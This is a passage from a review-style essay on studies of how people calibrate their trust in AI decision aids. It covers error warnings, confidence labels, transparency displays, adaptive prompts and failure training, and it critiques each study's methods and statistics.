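A much simpler intervention is to tell people how often an aid is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to imagine diagnosing a fictitious disease. The students classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A supposed AI system suggested an answer for the first 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified another 25 samples without its help.

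Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The table shows how often each group got the 40/60 samples wrong and its later estimate of the AI's error rate, which was actually 17%.

| What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was gone | Estimated AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
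| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The only statistically significant difference was in the second half of the samples with AI help, where the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group given no figure. The two wordings did not differ significantly, so the claim that it's better to emphasise errors than accuracy needs more support.

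The warning did not make people less accurate on samples where the AI was right, so they rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. This looks like better resolution. But the warning did not identify which recommendations were wrong. Participants could see the cells and had practised classifying them, so the warning probably just made them look more carefully. If they hadn't been able to check the samples, it could only have made them more suspicious of every recommendation.

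The group given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at about 6 percentage points too high on average, while the "20% wrong" group was about 11 points too high. A researcher who measured calibration as the gap between belief and reliability would conclude that the warning did harm, even though the people who received it made the fewest errors.

A second experiment found that a general warning about possible errors and biases also helped. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but people who had AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone, apparently because the warning didn't fully make up for bad advice.

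### Showing people a model's limitations

A more detailed warning might show how a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 British adults, using an AI system that predicted whether skin lesions were cancerous. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the prediction, a score for its reliability and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it. They then rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy. The most accurate estimators could earn a bonus.

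Participants received one of five introductions. The simplest had no examples, and three showed either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last added a demonstration that rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of an image could greatly alter the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

The demonstration had little effect. It made no significant difference to scores on the final trust questionnaire after Ventura and colleagues accounted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI. Its effect on ratings of individual cases was inconsistent. When the researchers compared people's trust with six measures of the system's performance, the demonstration group differed significantly from the group with no examples on only three. It never differed clearly from the group that saw the same examples without the demonstration.

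Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases. This isn't very surprising, because participants never found out which lesions were cancerous and so had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. However, much of that 31% could arise simply because the system's accuracy differed between sets of cases. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, someone whose cases included 72% correct predictions would be 2 points off, while someone whose cases included 50% would be 20 points off. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in this gap without having influenced anyone's trust. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained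 about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%, so the two may have mattered about equally.

The main analyses combined each person's ratings over all 15 cases, so they measure the level of trust better than they measure whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. Ratings of trust in a prediction and of its trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.93, so people may have been reporting one general impression.

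### Confidence labels

Information given with each recommendation is more likely to improve resolution because it can differ between good and bad advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested confidence labels with 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers alone. They then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own.

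The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence was "calibrated" on eight puzzles, meaning high when the AI was right or low when it was wrong. On seven, its confidence was high when it was wrong or low when it was right, and on the other five it was medium. "Calibrated" here is closer in meaning to resolution than to calibration in the usual sense.

With calibrated labels, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first answer to their final one. With miscalibrated labels it rose by 2 points. (The paper's summary gives these figures as percentages, but they are differences between two accuracy rates, so someone who went from 30% to 50% would have gained 20.)

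Low confidence was especially harmful when the AI was right, because it led people to reject correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for people whose first answer was wrong when the AI's was correct. It is above 1 if they end up wrong more often than they accept the advice. The index was 0.54 when the AI expressed high confidence and 6.29 when it expressed low confidence. High confidence in wrong answers did less harm. Participants who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up.

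The result shows that people follow confidence labels, but every participant saw labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than none. The comparison is also between puzzles, not groups of people. Each participant saw accurate and inaccurate labels mixed together, so over the whole task high confidence was a poor sign that the AI was right. People who accept high-confidence answers and ignore low-confidence ones will do well on exactly the puzzles where the labels are accurate, even if they haven't become any better at judging the AI.

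Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly noticed when labels were misleading, because participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the labels were calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The AI's apparent certainty affected these ratings much more, with confident advice averaging 2.48 and hesitant advice 1.87.

### Why a different confidence display didn't help

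Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared people who saw confidence information with people who didn't. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles each time based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. An aid that was right 75% of the time recommended a vehicle, and the students learned after each mission whether it had been right.

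For about half of the participants, the aid also labeled its confidence as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These participants knew that the labels meant 90% and 60%, and the figures were accurate. Everyone used the aid with both low and high transparency. With low transparency, it showed only the weight it gave each factor. With high transparency, it also showed its calculations, including the conditions they accounted for, such as rain.

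Confidence information changed what people did from one mission to the next:

| Aid's confidence | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |

When labels showed that the aid was highly confident, people relied on it more, accepting more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, did not change significantly. Over the whole task, people who saw the labels did no better than people who didn't (average d′ of 1.98 and 1.99, respectively).

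The two experiments seem to disagree partly because their comparisons differed. Fregosi and colleagues compared accurate labels with misleading ones, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues compared accurate labels with none. Misleading labels can do harm even if accurate ones help little.

The labels were also less informative in the vehicle task. On the puzzles with calibrated labels, the AI was always right when its confidence was high and always wrong when it was low. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely right than wrong, so the label alone never justified rejecting the advice.

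Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the vehicle labels could have helped. Participants were right about 83% of the time when they practised without the aid. An ideal user with the same ability would combine their own evidence with the aid's advice perfectly. If their errors were independent of the aid's and they knew only that it was 75% reliable, they would be right about 86.5% of the time. If they also knew which recommendations were 90% reliable and which were 60% reliable, they would be right about 88% of the time. The labels would therefore improve even an ideal user's accuracy by less than two percentage points, which is hard to detect in an experiment of this size. The participants' results imply that they were right about 85% of the time with the labels and 84% without them.

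The puzzle solvers had much more to gain. In a pilot study, people working alone answered only 26% of such puzzles correctly, so the solvers had little else to help them decide whether to accept an answer.

Tatasciore and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that graded warnings have helped people who had a second task. Someone with no time to check the aid's advice may depend more on its confidence.

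High transparency did help. Participants accepted 91% of correct advice with it and 86% without it, and average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They also decided about a second faster and reported a slightly lower workload. Calculated as before, their overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%.

The detailed display probably helped because it let participants check the advice itself. For example, if the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its calculations. A confidence label shows only how likely a mistake is, so the person still has to find it. Oddly, though, participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice with high transparency (73% compared with 72%). The display seems to have helped them mainly by confirming good advice.

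High transparency therefore improved resolution and raised trust from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. The aid was equally reliable in both conditions, so a researcher who looked only at the gap between trust and reliability might count this rise as a step towards overtrust. It could equally be a reasonable response to an aid whose work is easier to check. But each added display is also something people can trust too much. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one study in which unreliable cues about uncertainty led to overtrust, and another in which more information about how a model works made people worse at catching its mistakes.

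### Prompts that respond to the user

Most interventions give everyone the same information, including people who don't need it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tried to detect poor calibration from people's behavior and prompt them only when it appeared. Their 70 participants looked for potholes in road images from a simulated drone, choosing at each of 24 checkpoints whether to inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone.

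The method infers overtrust or undertrust in four steps:

1. The system estimates how likely the automation and the person each are to do the next inspection correctly.
2. It records the person's choice. Choosing the automation implies that they think it is better than they are, while choosing to inspect by hand implies the opposite.
3. It flags the choice as overtrust if the person chose the automation when they would probably do better, or as undertrust if they inspected by hand when the automation would probably do better.
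4. If the current choice and at least one of the previous two have the same flag, it displays the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

The automation was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a thunderstorm. In a separate test, 32 other people inspected similar images by hand and were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm. The best policy was therefore to use the automation in good weather and inspect by hand in the storm. The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. All participants could see a continuous display of the automation's reliability, but they never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

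| Order of weather | Prompts | Inspected by hand, first weather | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Without prompts, people who started in good weather hardly reacted to the storm, even though the display showed that the automation had become much less reliable. With prompts, they inspected half the images by hand, which would raise the expected share of correct inspections in the storm by about six percentage points. People who started in bad weather also adjusted faster with prompts, but those without prompts had largely caught up by the second storm.

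The prompts moved reliance in the right direction in both kinds of weather, so they did more than shift its overall level. That is better evidence of calibration than a rise in one condition would be. The prompts improved what Lee and See call temporal specificity, at least in behaviour. However, Okamura and Yamada compared periods within each group and did not directly test whether the groups with and without prompts differed.

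It's less clear that trust changed. Participants didn't rate their trust, and the method assumes that people choose whichever option they think is more accurate. Someone who left an image to the drone in a storm because they wanted to finish early would count as overtrusting it. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge this problem and suggest adding what people gain and lose from each choice to the calculation. People may also have obeyed the message without revising their opinion of the drone.

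The prompts work only if the system can determine whether the person or the automation is better at the next inspection. With that information, a designer could assign the inspection to the better one without asking. The method therefore makes most sense where a person must keep the final decision. It also fits Torner's suggestion that trust ratings might be used to calibrate reliance, although prompts can raise or lower reliance and Torner's ratings only raised it.

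### How the starting point affects the verdict

An intervention that raises trust indiscriminately will look like it improves calibration if participants start out trusting too little. Suppose an aid is 80% reliable and participants' trust starts at 50 out of 100. A friendlier voice adds 20 points, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 10. If their trust had started at 90, the same voice might have raised it to 100 and doubled the gap from 10 points to 20. Researchers would recommend the voice after the first experiment and reject it after the second, even though it gives participants no information about the aid in either.

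The puzzle and tissue experiments began with conditions that favoured opposite interventions. The AI solved about half of the puzzles and people solved about a quarter, so the average participant stood to gain from accepting more of its answers. In the tissue task, people could classify nearly every sample correctly on their own, while the AI was wrong on about a sixth, so almost anything that made people accept less advice would have improved their accuracy or at least done no harm. These two studies therefore don't show that either confident labels or warnings are good in general.

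Researchers can guard against this by testing an intervention with both a good aid and a bad one. If the intervention raises trust in the good aid and lowers trust in the bad one, it must have given people some information about reliability. Okamura and Yamada's changes of weather allowed this comparison. Tatasciore and colleagues used only one level of overall reliability, but they measured how people responded to good and bad advice, so they could still separate discrimination from a general readiness to agree.

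### Practice with failures

Another approach is to let people see an aid fail before they depend on it. Wischnewski and colleagues report a study in which training helped a team of people and an autonomous agent reach a calibrated level of trust, and they suggest that training could soften the reaction to falling reliability. The driving experiments suggest that seeing a failure may not be enough unless people also understand it. In the first experiment, all participants experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice, and their trust still dropped when the car failed again. In the second, drivers who experienced the practice malfunction and had its cause explained showed almost no drop. This evidence is limited because it compares separate experiments with small groups.

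Failures in training can also make people trust a good aid too little. Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI system fail early tend to follow its advice less, but may become too reluctant to use it. Suppose a trainer wants to show the radar operator plenty of errors from an aid that is 95% reliable, and chooses ten vessels, five of which the aid mislabels. An operator who learns by counting and starts with α = 7.5 and β = 2.5 would finish the training with a reliability estimate of 12.5 / 20, or 63%. To avoid this, the trainer would have to tell the operator that the errors are a selected sample. It would help even more to choose vessels that show when errors happen, for example by pairing each bad label given in fog with a good one given in clear weather. The training would then aim to improve resolution, without giving the operator a reason to lower their trust in every label.

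### Do the effects last?

Very little evidence shows whether any of these interventions still works in a later session. None of the experiments with drivers, tissue samples, skin lesions, puzzles, vehicles or drones tested the same people again on another day. Nkusi and colleagues' two-week driving study can't settle the question, because its two groups differed before the first drive.

Results within sessions give some reason to doubt that the effects last. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the groups no longer differed significantly once the AI was gone, so the warning had no clear effect on people's later decisions. Participants with the drone also seem to have needed new prompts when the weather changed. For the group that began in good weather, prompts during the first storm appeared in 48% of cases at the third to fifth checkpoints and 19% at the next three. Prompts presumably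 became less frequent because people were adjusting to that storm, but they may not have learned a rule that they would apply to the next one.

The effects of a briefing and a display may also last for different lengths of time. An operator can forget a briefing by the following week, whereas a display is there every time they use the aid. But people may stop reading a display that rarely shows anything new, and Wischnewski and colleagues expect information that never adapts to the user to become redundant after repeated use. To find out whether an intervention has taught people something, researchers would have to use it in the first session, remove it, and compare trust and reliance with an untreated group's in a later session.
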